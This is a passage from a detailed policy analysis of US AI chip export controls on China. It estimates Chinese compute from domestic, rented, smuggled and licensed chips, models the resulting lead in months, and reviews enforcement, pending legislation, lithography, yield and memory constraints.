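- RAND's *China's AI Models Are Closing the Gap* (2025) put the American share of compute at 77% and the Chinese share at 12%, a ratio of 6.4.
- Epoch AI's *Geopolitics of AI* reports that 72% of the AI compute sold since 2022 has ended up in the United States and about 10% in China, including China's own chips. The ratio is 7.2.

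None of these shares is precise, and counts by location leave out chips that Chinese companies rent abroad. ChinaTalk's *How Much Compute Does China Have?* includes an estimate of those rented chips. It measures compute in H100-equivalents, the number of Nvidia H100s that would have the same arithmetic speed. It estimates that Chinese companies could use about 2.8 million H100-equivalents out of roughly 20 million worldwide, with a 90% range of 1.8 to 4.8 million. The 2.8 million includes about 900,000 from Chinese chipmakers, 460,000 from legal imports, 450,000 from smuggling and just over a million from chips rented abroad.

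About a year of very tight controls could plausibly produce a ratio of 11, because the chip supply grows so quickly that new chips soon make up most of the stock. If the American stock grows 2.5-fold in a year, 60% of it is new at the end of that year. If the ratio starts at 7 and new chips arrive at 21 to 1, the ratio in the total stock would rise to about 12 after one year and 16 after two. With new chips at 49 to 1, it would reach 14 after one year and 25 after two.

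A compute advantage of 16 to 25 times by 2028 would give a lead of about 8.5 to 10 months at the best-guess rate of improvement in methods. If methods did not improve, the lead would be 21 to 24 months. Anthropic's range is therefore close to what near-perfect chip controls would produce if chips were all that mattered.

### What the lead would require

The United States needs R to equal g for a 12-month lead and g squared for a 24-month lead. An 11-fold advantage therefore gives a 12-month lead only if China's effective compute grows no more than 11-fold a year. If training compute grows fivefold a year, methods can improve no more than 2.2-fold a year. For a 24-month lead, China's effective compute could grow no more than 3.3-fold a year, which is slower than training compute alone has been growing. An 11-fold advantage is too small for 24 months, the upper end of Anthropic's range, unless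 the controls also slow that growth or American developers have better methods.

Each doubling of the compute ratio adds about two months at the best-guess growth rate, or about five with chips alone, whatever the starting ratio. Without smuggled and rented chips, ChinaTalk's total of 2.8 million would fall to about 1.4 million. If a complete clampdown on these leaks, which Anthropic wants to close, had kept all of those chips out of Chinese hands, the lag would be roughly two months longer at the best-guess rate, or five and a half with chips alone.

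Rented chips are the most uncertain part of that calculation. King (2026), in *How much US compute is China renting from the cloud?*, estimates that Chinese companies rent between 670,000 and 9 million H100-equivalents, probably near the low end. The upper figure counts all the compute that cloud companies might have had available to rent out. If Chinese companies used that much, losing their smuggled and rented chips would set them back six months at the best-guess rate and 15 months with chips alone.

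A constant lead requires a constant ratio of American to Chinese compute, but China's total compute can still grow. If the American stock grows 2.5-fold a year, China's can grow just as fast without shortening the lead, and would be more than six times as large after two years. AI Frontiers' *The Right Way to Sell Chips to China* focuses on protecting the relative advantage, and argues that it depends as much on the quantity of chips sold as on their quality. A ban on only the newest chips would not hold the ratio steady if China could buy enough older ones.

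Export controls are also only part of the reason the ratio is so high. Epoch AI estimates that China's six leading AI companies earn about a tenth as much from AI as OpenAI and Anthropic together. In written testimony to the House select committee on China, Kyle Chan lists access to capital as well as access to compute among the constraints on the Chinese industry. Chinese companies might therefore buy fewer chips than their American rivals even in an open market, so the controls account for only some of the months of lead that the compute gap explains.

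### Does the model fit the record?

A ratio of 7 implies a lag of six months at the best-guess growth rate. Chinese models trailed by an average of seven months from 2023 to 2025, and by about four and a half to eight months between January and August 2026. In cyber operations, Epoch AI's *Data Insights* put Z.ai's GLM-5.3, the best open-weight model, six to seven months behind the best closed models in October 2026. With chips alone, the model gives a lag of 14.5 months, about twice the usual gap. The measured gap briefly reached 14 months in 2024 but has since been much shorter, so Chinese developers have been gaining from something besides chips.

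This agreement only weakly supports the model. Ho's range for improvement in methods allows any lag from about four to ten months, so most measured gaps would have fitted. The model also doesn't explain why the gap moved between four and 14 months while the compute ratio changed slowly. If the ratio rose from 5 in 2024 to 7 in 2026, the lag should have lengthened by only one month, which is too little to detect.

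Distillation could have produced the same result. If shared methods improve only threefold a year, a ratio of 7 implies a lag of 8.6 months, and copied model outputs might explain why the gaps in 2026 were shorter. Anthropic's explanation fits best if methods improve slowly. If they improve tenfold a year or more, compute and shared methods explain nearly all of the observed gap, leaving little for distillation to explain.

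Spending by individual companies gives a harder test, and here Z.ai has done better than its compute would suggest. OpenAI's research compute in 2024 cost about 23 times as much as Z.ai's in the year to June 2025, which implies a lag of nearly ten months at the best-guess rate. Z.ai's model was only six to seven months behind in cyber operations, an area where Chinese models have tended to do badly. The spending figures are old, and Z.ai has raised money since, but OpenAI's budget has grown too. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* reports that OpenAI has committed about $50 billion to compute in 2026, roughly triple its 2025 budget.

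### One company or a whole country

National totals can mislead because individual companies train models, and none can use its country's entire stock of compute. Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute* estimates that OpenAI used 10% to 15% of the world's working AI compute at the end of 2025, and that the five best-supplied American developers together probably used less than half. If all of the world's 20 million H100-equivalents were working, OpenAI used 2 to 3 million, about as many as ChinaTalk estimates for all Chinese companies combined.

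China could therefore narrow the gap by concentrating its chips. If one Chinese developer had received a third of the country's 2.8 million chips, OpenAI's compute advantage over it would have been only two- or threefold, or two to four months at the best-guess rate. *Securing the AGI Laurel*, from the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS), argues that Beijing will probably attempt this, and that national totals matter less than whether one Chinese developer can assemble enough chips to match the leaders. IAPS's *Assessing Outcomes of H200 Exports to China* calculates that 280,000 H200s would have given DeepSeek as much compute as Colossus 2, SpaceX's data centre in Tennessee, had in March 2026.

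Huawei's data centre in Horinger, Inner Mongolia, shows little sign of such concentration. Epoch AI's *Huawei Horinger* estimates its capacity at 81,000 H100-equivalents, about 7% of Colossus 2's, and projects 141,000 for early 2028, when Meta's Hyperion site should have 3.7 million. Chinese companies may have access to larger clusters abroad, particularly in Malaysia, but American law could cut off rented chips more easily than chips already in China.

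RAND concludes more broadly that export controls affect a whole industry more than any single training run. It compares compute to factory equipment. A manufacturer with few production lines can still make one flagship product, but it makes fewer units at a higher cost and can't try out as many new designs. Similarly, a country with a tenth of the compute can set aside enough for one strong model, but it will have fewer leading developers, train fewer models at a time and serve fewer users. On this view, the American advantage lies mostly in how widely the country can use AI, so a short gap between the best models doesn't prove that the controls have failed.

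RAND's commentary also predicted that Chinese models would probably match American ones in 2025, but the gap on Epoch's index never fell below four months that year. A shortage of compute evidently holds back a country's best model as well as its wider industry, though by less than the national ratio suggests.

Concentrating enough chips for a frontier training run should also become harder. The compute in such a run has been growing fivefold a year and the supply of new chips 2.5-fold, so the share of the supply that one run needs has been doubling annually. At that pace, a frontier run that needs 1% of the American supply today would need 8% in three years. For a country with an eleventh of the American supply, the same run would take 11% now and 88% then. CSIS expects a single frontier model to require millions of chips by 2030, too many for China to gather from smuggling, older imports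 and its own factories. The compute ratio may therefore become a better guide to the gap, and tight controls would matter more in 2029 than they did in 2025.

### Experiments, customers and methods

A follower can also save on experiments. OpenAI's final training runs cost about $480 million of its $5 billion research budget in 2024. A company that already knew which methods worked could have paid for the same runs with a tenth of the money, which would offset most of an 11-fold disadvantage. Denain and Wu looked for this pattern in the Chinese companies' accounts and found mixed evidence. OpenAI outspent MiniMax 35 to 1 on research compute but only 15 to 1 on final runs, as expected if MiniMax was learning from the leaders. For Z.ai the ratios were much closer, at 23 to 1 on research compute and 18 to 1 on final runs. Chinese companies evidently still experiment a lot, but the comparison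 is weak evidence because it covers only three companies and has wide margins of error.

Customers compete with researchers for the same chips. Epoch AI's *The Epoch Brief* (2026) reported in June that demand for model output seemed to be growing much faster than the capacity to supply it. A Chinese developer with a popular model must either turn customers away or take chips from research, while a rival with more chips can serve more customers and do more research. But comparing chips by arithmetic speed understates how well China can serve its users. Nvidia designed the H20 chip to comply with American limits on arithmetic speed, but gave it fast memory, which matters more for running models. China's 1.5 million H20s equal only 224,000 H100s in arithmetic speed, although ChinaTalk judges an H20 arguably better than an H100 at running models. Reinforcement learning consists largely of running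 the model on practice problems, so these chips help with part of training too.

Assuming equal methods probably understates the follower's lag. American developers keep many of their methods secret, and some methods help only at large scale. Epoch AI describes an experiment from the paper *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* that compared the transformer, the design behind most current language models, with an older design called the LSTM. To get the same result, the transformer needed about a sixth of the LSTM's compute in small training runs, and only a twenty-sixth in runs 30 times larger. Part of what looks like yearly improvement in methods may come from using a few old ideas in ever larger runs. A country without the chips for such runs would miss that part of the improvement, and its lag would be closer to the figure for chips alone.

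The model can include a lead in methods as a multiplier on R. If Chinese methods are six months behind and methods improve tenfold a year, American methods are about 3.2 times as efficient. An 11-fold advantage in chips then becomes a 35-fold advantage in effective compute, and the lag rises from about seven months to 11. For a 12-month lag, American developers would have to stay eight months ahead in methods. For a 24-month lag, they would have to stay more than two years ahead, in a field where researchers publish, change employers and can study one another's models within hours of release.

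## What do chip export controls restrict, and how much gets through?

By December 2026, American rules restricted every major route by which Chinese companies get advanced AI chips, but about two-thirds of the computing power those companies could use still came from American-designed chips. Chips rented abroad made up the largest part, and the United States did not restrict renting until 19 November. Without rented, smuggled and licensed chips, Chinese developers would be about three and a half months further behind if methods improve at the best-guess rate, or eight and a half months if chips were all that mattered.

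### The rules in December 2026

The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), part of the Commerce Department, administers the controls. It measures chips mainly by total processing performance (TPP), which is the chip's speed in trillions of operations a second multiplied by the bit length of the numbers it works on. Nvidia's H100 performs about 989 trillion operations a second on 16-bit numbers, so its TPP is about 15,800.

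A data-centre chip needs an export licence for China once its total processing performance (TPP) reaches 4,800. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Implementation of Additional Export Controls* (2023) added a test of performance per square millimetre, so that buyers could not avoid the limit by wiring together many small chips.

For the most powerful chips, officials presume that they will refuse the licence. They have judged weaker ones case by case since 15 January 2026, when the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026) took effect. To qualify, a chip needs a TPP below 21,000 and memory that moves less than 6,500 gigabytes a second. The limits fall just above AMD's MI325X and well below Nvidia's Blackwell generation:

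| Chip | TPP | Memory speed (GB/s) | Applications to sell to China |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nvidia H20 | 2,368 | 4,000 | Case by case |
| Nvidia H200 | 15,800 | 4,800 | Case by case |
| AMD MI325X | 20,900 | 6,000 | Case by case |
| Nvidia B200 (Blackwell) | 36,000 | 8,000 | Presumption of denial |

The seller must certify that American customers will not wait longer for their orders and that shipments of the product to China will not exceed half of those to American customers. An independent American laboratory must test the chips, and the buyer must screen anyone who will use them remotely.

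The restrictions depend on where the buyer is headquartered as well as where the chips are going. A seller needs a licence to supply a Chinese company's data centre in Malaysia, and the application faces a presumption of denial even for an H200. But the rules do not cover sales to Chinese firms inside the United States. In *After Jensen Huang's Testimony, Can Washington Stop AI Chip Smuggling?*, an analysis for the Council on Foreign Relations, McGuire links this loophole to one of the largest suspected cases of diversion.

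Until November 2026 the controls covered the sale of chips but not their rental. Sellers now need a licence for advanced chips if they know that a data centre anywhere in the world will use them to provide more than 12 million TPP, or about 760 H100s, to companies headquartered in China or other countries under an American arms embargo. DeepSeek reported training its V3 model in 2024 on 2,048 chips with the same TPP as the H100, so the limit is well below what even an economical developer needed two years earlier. Linked data centres count as one, according to the law firm Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026), so an operator cannot avoid the limit by dividing a cluster between buildings.

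The same rule requires licences for shipments to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil, unless the customer is an American company and the monthly reports are in order. It also exempts the recommendation systems of online shops and social media companies (Stan, 2026, *US curbs China's remote access to AI chips in overseas data centres*). Chips used to recommend videos can also train language models, so officials will need to know how a customer such as ByteDance uses its chips.

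American law covers AI chips that foreign factories make with American technology, and allied governments mostly control other parts of the supply chain. The Netherlands and Japan have required licences to export advanced chipmaking machines since 2023. Taiwan added Huawei and SMIC, China's largest contract chipmaker, to its own list of restricted buyers in June 2025. Malaysia controls the export and transit of advanced AI chips under a 2025 directive, which its trade ministry explains in *Industry Guideline in Compliance to Directive of Strategic Trade Controller No.1/2025*.

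### Has Washington held one policy long enough?

| Date | Change | Effect |
|---|---|---|
| October 2022 | First controls on advanced chips for China | Tighter |
| October 2023 | Test of performance density; Chinese-owned buyers covered worldwide | Tighter |
| December 2024 | Limits on fast memory and more chipmaking tools | Tighter |
| January 2025 | AI Diffusion framework, with licences worldwide | Tighter |
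| April 2025 | Licence requirement halts H20 sales | Tighter |
| May 2025 | Commerce announces it will not enforce the diffusion framework | Looser |
| July–August 2025 | H20 sales allowed again, for 15% of the revenue | Looser |
| September 2025 | Controls extended to affiliates of blacklisted companies | Tighter |
| November 2025 | Affiliates rule suspended for a year | Looser |
| January 2026 | Case-by-case review for the H200 | Looser |
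| June 2026 | BIS confirms limits on Chinese-owned buyers abroad | Tighter |
| November 2026 | Limits on remote access | Tighter |

For the first two and a half years, every major change tightened the controls, often because Nvidia had designed a chip to fit the previous limits. The 2022 rule restricted chips that were both powerful and fast at exchanging data, so Nvidia sold China the A800 and H800, which exchanged data more slowly. The 2023 rule dropped the data-exchange condition, and Nvidia responded with the H20, whose total processing performance (TPP) of 2,368 is just under a lower threshold of 2,400.

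The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion*, issued in the last days of the Biden administration, would have extended the licence system to most of the world and added controls on the weights of the most advanced closed models. Industry and several allies objected, and in May 2025 the Trump administration said it would not enforce the framework.

That announcement created confusion about chip sales to Chinese-owned companies outside China. The Jakarta Post's *US to halt Nvidia AI chip shipments to Chinese firms outside China* (2026) attributes the opening for these sales to the decision not to enforce the framework. *BIS Confirms Advanced Chip License Requirements Extend to D:5 and Macau-Headquartered Entities* (2026) explains that, in the bureau's view, the licence requirement predated the framework and had never lapsed, though the bureau took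 a year to make that clear.

The affiliates rule, which extended restrictions on blacklisted companies to the firms they own, lasted an even shorter time. The Bureau of Industry and Security (2025) suspended it within two months. In *A Playbook for Winning the AI Race*, Chung, a former US intelligence officer, describes this as a concession made in exchange for China suspending its own controls on rare earths, the metals used in magnets and electronics. Chung worries that companies and allies will now expect Washington to trade away other controls.

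The US government has kept the core of its policy, denying China the most advanced chips, for more than four years and under two presidents. It has been less consistent about slightly less advanced chips. Between May 2025 and January 2026, it loosened the rules four times and tightened them once. Even a brief loosening can have lasting effects because the chips sold during it stay in China for years, although they matter less as the total stock grows.

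The November 2026 rule could end the same way as the affiliates rule. China's Commerce Ministry threatened countermeasures a day after Washington released it, according to EconoTimes' *China Warns of Countermeasures Over U.S. Data-Center Chip Rule* (2026). In *BIS Issues Rule Addressing Remote Access to American Super Intelligence Technology* (2026), the Bureau of Industry and Security said, unusually, that the Treasury and the National Security Council had written the rule and directed its release. According to Rhodium Group's *Recursive Self-Denial*, Washington will most likely settle between making deals with Beijing and strictly enforcing the controls. That could preserve some lead, but Anthropic's proposal needs strict enforcement.

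### Smuggling

In ChinaTalk's estimate of Chinese compute, the most complete available, smuggled chips account for about 450,000 H100-equivalents, or 16% of the total. Individual cases suggest this is at least plausible. In the Supermicro case, prosecutors allege that servers worth $2.5 billion were diverted. If an eight-chip server costs roughly $300,000 to $500,000, that one alleged scheme involved 40,000 to 67,000 chips, or about 9% to 15% of ChinaTalk's smuggling figure.

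Juniewicz compared customs records for Epoch AI in *Trade data consistent with $3B of chips smuggled to China via Malaysia*, and found that China recorded $3.8 billion of server imports from Malaysia in 2024 and 2025, while Malaysia recorded only $0.6 billion of exports to China. Smuggling would explain the difference, because the exporter has to deceive Malaysian officials, but the importer breaks no American law by declaring the servers in China. At the same server prices, the missing $3.2 billion would buy about 50,000 to 85,000 chips. However, mismatched customs figures can have innocent causes, and some of these servers may be the ones in the Supermicro case.

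The research firm SemiAnalysis reports in *No Red Flags* (Nanos, Patel and Sherman, 2026) that more than 1.5 gigawatts of restricted Nvidia chips ended up in China. An H100 uses about 1.4 kilowatts including its share of the server and cooling, so 1.5 gigawatts would power roughly a million of them, more than twice ChinaTalk's figure for smuggling. The difference would be smaller if SemiAnalysis counted chips that entered China before the rules covered them.

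Smugglers do not depend on any single route. *Covert Compute* (Kondi, 2026), a report for the Washington research group C4ADS, uses Chinese government records and Southeast Asian trade data to trace purchases by Chinese universities, shipments through Southeast Asia and the ownership of one large importer. When officials shut down one front company, its customers can turn to another. But enforcement can still raise prices. The black-market price of a rack of Nvidia's B300 chips had risen to $2.8 million by November 2026, according to *Nvidia cracks down on overseas cloud AI GPU rentals for China* (Downing, 2026). At such prices, a Chinese developer gets less computing power from the same budget even if officials catch no shipments.

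### Chips rented abroad

ChinaTalk estimates that Chinese companies rent just over a million H100-equivalents outside China, or 36% of their total. Grunewald (2026), in *What's going on with Jensen Huang, Megaspeed, and export controls?*, also concludes that smuggled and rented chips together make up almost half of China's AI compute. The number of rented chips is very uncertain, with King's estimates ranging from 670,000 to 9 million.

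Megaspeed, a Singapore company, shows how renting and smuggling can overlap. It bought at least $4.6 billion worth of Nvidia servers to rent to Alibaba and other Chinese companies. In November 2023, three weeks after Washington extended the controls to Chinese-headquartered buyers everywhere, a newly created Singapore company took ownership of it. Suppliers could ship to Megaspeed without a licence because it was a Singapore company on paper. Nvidia certified it as a cloud provider four days after the ownership change. According to McGuire, Megaspeed had no customers or experience running data centres at the time, and it ended the year with $5.7 million in cash.

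Nvidia reportedly put Megaspeed on an internal "do not sell" list in June 2025, but Megaspeed still received chips from other Nvidia customers. One of its main suppliers had been Aivres, the American affiliate of the blacklisted Chinese server maker Inspur. Aivres can buy advanced chips without a licence because it is in the United States. A federal indictment alleges that Megaspeed helped divert AI technology to China, and the company denies wrongdoing, according to The Business Times' *New export controls put on fast track after Jensen Huang hearing* (2026).

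*US reviews China's remote access to Nvidia chips* (Stanciuc, 2026) reported that the Commerce Department began mapping Chinese rentals of Nvidia chips after Moonshot released Kimi K3 in July 2026. The November rule followed about three months later. Data centres that already served Chinese customers above the limit have 90 days, until 17 February 2027, to obtain a licence. Every measurement of the gap so far therefore comes from a period when Chinese developers could rent American chips legally.

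Evading the rule by splitting the chips into small lots would be difficult. Supplying a million H100-equivalents in lots of fewer than 760 would require more than 1,300 unconnected data centres, which a developer could not use for one large training run. Hiding the customer's identity would be easier. A seller needs a licence only if it knows that the data centre will serve Chinese companies, and Megaspeed's history shows how a change of ownership can hide a connection to China. The rule's effect also depends on how many licences BIS grants.

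Some supporters of export controls see advantages in renting computing power to Chinese customers instead of selling them chips. Chung would let American cloud companies do this because they could cut off access in a crisis, whereas a buyer would keep the chips. Renting would preserve American control, but it would also let Chinese developers keep training models, which conflicts with the aim of a longer lead.

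### Licensed sales

Legal imports account for 460,000 H100-equivalents in ChinaTalk's estimate, or 16%. About half of that consists of H20s.

Washington's quickest reversal was on Nvidia's H20 chip. In April 2025 the government required a licence for the H20 because of its memory and data-exchange speeds, and Nvidia's sales of the chip stopped. In July the administration agreed to let sales resume, and in August it arranged to take 15% of the revenue. Beijing then discouraged Chinese companies from buying the chip.

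In December 2025 President Trump announced that Nvidia could sell the much faster H200 to China in return for 25% of the revenue, and the January rule put this into practice. An H200 has the same arithmetic speed as an H100, so a million of them would increase Chinese compute by more than a third and shorten the lag by about one month at the best-guess rate, or a little over two months with chips alone. Total sales would be capped at half of American sales, so the cap rises as American sales grow.

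Jensen Huang, Nvidia's chief executive, argues that the United States benefits when the world builds its AI on American technology, as long as Americans get the best chips first and in greater numbers. The January rule tries to meet both conditions. Critics such as Chung argue that a sale gives China computing power that Washington can never take back, and that Beijing will try to replace American chips whether or not it can buy them. Chinese demand seems strong. Anthropic quotes an executive at a large Chinese cloud company who called the effect of access to restricted American chips "huge, really huge".

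### What each leak is worth in months

The simple model of the lead can convert these amounts into time. If Chinese companies have 2.8 million H100-equivalents and lose x million of them, the American advantage grows by a factor of 2.8 / (2.8 − x). Substituting this factor for R in the lag formula gives the added time.

| Source of chips | H100-equivalents | Share of Chinese compute | Added lag, best guess | Added lag, chips alone |
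|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rented abroad | About 1 million | 36% | 1.4 months | 3.3 months |
| Licensed sales | 460,000 | 16% | Half a month | 1.3 months |
| Smuggling | 450,000 | 16% | Half a month | 1.3 months |
| All three | 1.9 million | 68% | 3.5 months | 8.5 months |

Chinese chipmakers supply the remaining 32%. Part of that share also resulted from a failure of the controls, because the Taiwanese manufacturer TSMC made many chips that reached Huawei. The November rule tightens the checks that such manufacturers must make on their customers.

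Even a complete cut-off would probably not produce a 12-month lead by itself. If American companies have 72% of the world's 20 million H100-equivalents, they have about five times as many as Chinese companies, counting rented chips as China's. Cutting off all three outside sources would raise that ratio to about 16. China's lag would then rise from five months to eight and a half at the best-guess rate, or from 12 months to almost 21 with chips alone.

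Smuggling has led to prosecutions and a Senate hearing, but renting supplied about twice as much computing power, which suggests that renting deserves more attention than it gets in the public debate. Even if the SemiAnalysis estimate is right and smugglers have brought in about a million H100-equivalents, stopping them would add about one month to the lead at the best-guess rate, a small part of the lead that Anthropic wants.

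### The Nvidia hearing

Jensen Huang maintained for years that there was no evidence of chip smuggling, but on 3 December 2026 he told the Senate Banking Committee, "Regretfully, I do believe that computers are being smuggled" (Mollman, 2026, *Jensen Huang meets Senate scrutiny over AI and national security*). The hearing followed reports of his relationship with a former Megaspeed executive whom American officials suspect of ties to Chinese intelligence. Huang says he did not believe at the time that the executive had such ties.

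Huang denied that Nvidia had broken the rules. In his written testimony, he said he believed Nvidia had never sold restricted chips to a customer it thought was diverting them to China, and that he had not believed Megaspeed was doing so (Huang, *Statement of Jensen Huang*, 2026). He promised that Nvidia would keep investigating and cooperate with any government inquiry into Megaspeed. Senators were unconvinced. Tim Scott, the committee's Republican chairman, spoke of a possible "cover-up", and Elizabeth Warren, its senior Democrat, called the affair a "huge national security scandal" (The Straits Times, *Nvidia chief Jensen Huang acknowledges chip smuggling in bruising Senate grilling*, 2026).

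Nvidia's denial could be true even if smuggling is extensive, because it concerns what the company believed about its own customers, who can resell servers to others. McGuire considers the case a massive compliance failure at the very least, and thinks it shows the danger of relying on private companies to enforce export controls. McGuire regards establishing how many chips went to Megaspeed or on to China as the hearing's most important purpose, but the hearing did not establish this.

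The government has few resources to find out for itself how many chips get through. To cover its work on all controlled goods, Congress gave BIS about $191 million for the 2025 fiscal year and $235 million for 2026. Megaspeed alone spent about 20 times the 2026 budget on servers. A bill from Senators Jon Husted and Mark Warner would require a yearly public assessment of China's chips, data centres and attempts at evasion, according to IANS's *US senators target China tech loopholes* (2026). That assessment would help settle whether estimates like ChinaTalk's are roughly right.

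### Checking where chips are

The Chip Security Act, as introduced in 2025, would require exported advanced chips to have a way of verifying their location. In one method, a server at a known location sends the chip a coded message, the chip signs a reply with a secret key, and the server measures the delay. Signals travel through optical fibre at about 200 kilometres per millisecond, so if the round trip takes 10 milliseconds or less, the chip is at most 1,000 kilometres away. Mainland China is about 2,000 kilometres from Singapore at its nearest point, so a reply that fast to a server in Singapore would show that the chip was not in mainland China.

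Network delays can only make a chip seem further away than it is. They might cause false alarms for honest operators, but a smuggler could not fake a nearby location without extracting the chip's key. A smuggler could still disconnect the chip. The manufacturer would notice that it had stopped replying, perhaps months before an inspector would have, but the chip would already be gone. Making chips shut down when they fail to reply would deter smugglers more. Nvidia has publicly opposed such "kill switches" as a security risk, and China's internet regulator summoned the company in July 2025 over suspected tracking functions in the H20.

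Location checks would also not prevent remote access, the largest source of foreign compute. A chip in a Malaysian data centre that serves Alibaba would pass the check because it is where its owner says it is. Someone would also have to investigate the alarms, so the size of BIS would still limit enforcement. Chung nevertheless favours location checks because they could give more assurance than paperwork at a lower cost to companies. Nvidia has deployed a system called Fleet Intelligence to help detect smuggling, although Huang told senators that no company could stop smuggling alone.

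### Bills before Congress

Congress was close to writing some of the controls into law in December 2026. The House had included the AI Overwatch Act, the Chip Security Act and the MATCH Act, which deals with chipmaking machines, in its final version of the annual defence bill. The Business Times reported on 9 December that the bill was on track to pass within days. Lawmakers had started moving the three measures into the bill in July, according to *Beijing denounces US chip curbs as threat to global supply chains* (Chow, 2026), and the Nvidia scandal increased support for them. A year earlier, Nvidia and the White House had got a similar measure, the GAIN AI Act, removed. It would have made chipmakers serve American customers first.

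The Remote Access Security Act, which was not among the three, would give BIS explicit power to license access to chips over a network. The House passed it 369 to 22 in January 2026, but Nanos and colleagues still listed it as future legislation on 4 December. The November rule achieves part of the same aim by restricting the chips that go into a data centre. Morrison Foerster calls some of the rule's claims about earlier rentals contestable, so an act of Congress would give the policy a firmer legal basis. A future administration also could not drop that power as easily as the Trump administration dropped the diffusion framework.

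The AI Overwatch Act addresses the instability of the rules most directly, because it would bar sales of Blackwell-class chips to China regardless of the president's preference. But China already could not buy those chips legally, and the act would leave the H200 to case-by-case review. The act also guarantees the ban for only 18 months. If it became law in December 2026, the ban could expire in June 2028, midway through the year in which Anthropic sets its two scenarios.

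## Can Chinese developers make up for missing chips with their own hardware or better methods?

Chinese chipmakers supply about a third of the computing power that Chinese AI companies can use. They probably cannot replace the other two-thirds by 2028, because they lack the machines to make advanced processors in large numbers and the fast memory those processors need. Better methods have done more than domestic chips to keep Chinese developers close to the frontier, though American developers can adopt most of these methods too.

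### Lithography

Factories print circuits on silicon wafers by projecting light through a patterned mask, and light of a shorter wavelength prints finer patterns. Extreme ultraviolet (EUV) machines, which only the Dutch company ASML sells, use a wavelength of 13.5 nanometres. The best deep ultraviolet (DUV) machines, called immersion machines, use 193 nanometres and have a layer of water between the lens and the wafer to sharpen the image. A factory can print finer circuits with an immersion machine by splitting a pattern into several exposures, but each extra exposure takes time and can land slightly out of place.

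The United States has pressed the Netherlands since 2018 to keep EUV machines out of China, according to TechSpot's *China may have reverse-engineered an EUV machine*. SMIC therefore makes Huawei's processors on ASML's DUV machines. Epoch AI's 2026 study of Huawei reports that SMIC's best process fits 113 million transistors into a square millimetre, half as many as the TSMC process used for Nvidia's Rubin chips. Epoch expects this twofold gap to last through 2030.

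China began producing its own immersion lithography machines in 2026. The Standard's *China starts production of home grown immersion DUV chipmaking tools* reports that the state-owned manufacturer, Shanghai Aishengna, planned to build about five in 2026 and 20 in 2027, while ASML delivers about 130 a year. Tom's Hardware's *Chinese chipmaking tool roadmaps examined* (2026) adds that an earlier version resembled an ASML model from 2008 and that many critical parts still come from Japan. The first five machines still need testing and are not commercial-scale production, so they don't contradict the AI Futures Project's June forecast that production at that scale would begin in the mid-2030s. ChinaTechNews.com's *'Mid-2030s at the earliest'* (2026) nevertheless treated the July news as an embarrassment for the forecast.

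A Chinese prototype lithography machine in Shenzhen generates extreme ultraviolet (EUV) light but has not yet printed a wafer. The Chinese government wants working chips from it by 2028, but people close to the project consider 2030 more realistic.

Controls on servicing could hurt Chinese chipmakers sooner than controls on new sales. Lithography machines need regular maintenance and spare parts, and ASML machines already in China produce all of the country's advanced chips. The MATCH Act, as introduced in April 2026, would stop companies from servicing immersion machines at SMIC, Huawei, Hua Hong and the memory makers CXMT and YMTC, and would give the Netherlands and Japan 150 days to adopt matching rules. Chinese factories have prepared by hiring outside engineers and buying parts on the grey market, so a ban would probably reduce their output gradually.

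### Yield

Yield is the share of chips on a wafer that work. If defects fall at random with density D, the share of chips of area A without any defect is

Y = e^(−DA).

Defects reduce the yield of large chips most. In an example from Epoch AI, a phone chip of 137 square millimetres has a yield of 70%, while an AI processor of 800 square millimetres would have a yield of only 12% at the same defect density. Manufacturers can still use some faulty chips by switching off the damaged parts, but large chips remain at a disadvantage.

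Huawei seems to have responded to this problem by using smaller pieces of silicon. Its 2025 chip, the Ascend 910C, joins two pieces of about 665 square millimetres each. The Ascend 950, its main chip for 2026, uses two of about 400. At the defect density in Epoch's example, the smaller size would raise the yield of each piece from about 18% to 35%. The tradeoff is that the 950 has less rated processing power than the 910C.

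Export controls reduce yields by forcing SMIC to use repeated exposures and by limiting the tools that measure and inspect wafers. Chinese suppliers provide about a quarter of the measuring equipment that the country's factories buy, compared with 18% of the lithography equipment and more than 40% of the tools that etch wafers and deposit thin films. A servicing ban would lower yields further, since a machine that drifts out of alignment ruins more chips.

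### Memory

AI processors spend much of their time waiting for data. High-bandwidth memory (HBM) shortens the wait by placing stacks of memory chips beside the processor. South Korea's SK Hynix and Samsung and the American company Micron make nearly all of it. The United States restricted HBM sales to China in December 2024, but Chinese companies had already stockpiled about 13 million stacks.

That stockpile is running out. Epoch AI estimates that Huawei will make 1.5 million AI chips in 2026. Only 240,000 will use Chinese HBM, 750,000 will use slower memory, and the rest will depend on stockpiled or smuggled HBM. Huawei sells the chips with slower memory mainly for processing a user's request, a stage of inference that needs less memory speed than generating the answer.

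Kyle Chan told Congress in April that the main near-term bottleneck was the capacity to make advanced processors, while Epoch thinks it is HBM. News from the autumn supports Epoch's view. In September Huawei was quoting more than 250,000 yuan (about $37,000) for its Ascend 950DT, 20% to 50% more than two months earlier, because HBM had become so expensive, according to China Economic Review's *Chinese chipmakers raise prices as memory shortage hits* (2026). Downing (2026) reported in *China's memory giants have a record year* that no Chinese company was making HBM in volume by late November. In early December Huawei asked prospective buyers of a later chip, the 960DT, to supply their own HBM. Peddie (2026), in *Huawei claims it has designed its way around HBM*, says the company's researchers will present a custom memory design in February, but the design won't add to supply until someone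 can manufacture it.

The HBM shortage should ease as CXMT expands. Epoch estimates that Nvidia has 73 times as much usable HBM in 2026 as Chinese producers can supply to Huawei, and that the ratio will fall to 11 in 2028. By then Nvidia's chips should do nine times as much computing per gigabyte of memory as Huawei's, up from about three times, so the weakness of Huawei's processors will matter more. Because the MATCH Act names both CXMT and SMIC, a servicing ban could slow progress on both memory and processors.

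### Where the 4% and 2% figures come from

Anthropic's figures for Huawei's output as a share of Nvidia's, 4% and 2%, match those in *China's AI Chip Deficit*, an analysis by McGuire that the Council on Foreign Relations published in December 2025. McGuire multiplied the performance of each company's planned chips by the number it might make. The figures are from a deliberately generous case, in which Huawei makes two million chips in 2026 and four million in 2027. McGuire's median case assumes half as many. Anthropic therefore chose the figures less favourable to its own argument, although it presents them as a forecast rather than an upper estimate.

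| Estimate | Huawei's chips in 2026 | Computing power compared with Nvidia's |
|---|---|---|
| McGuire, high case | 2 million | 4% in 2026, 2% in 2027 |
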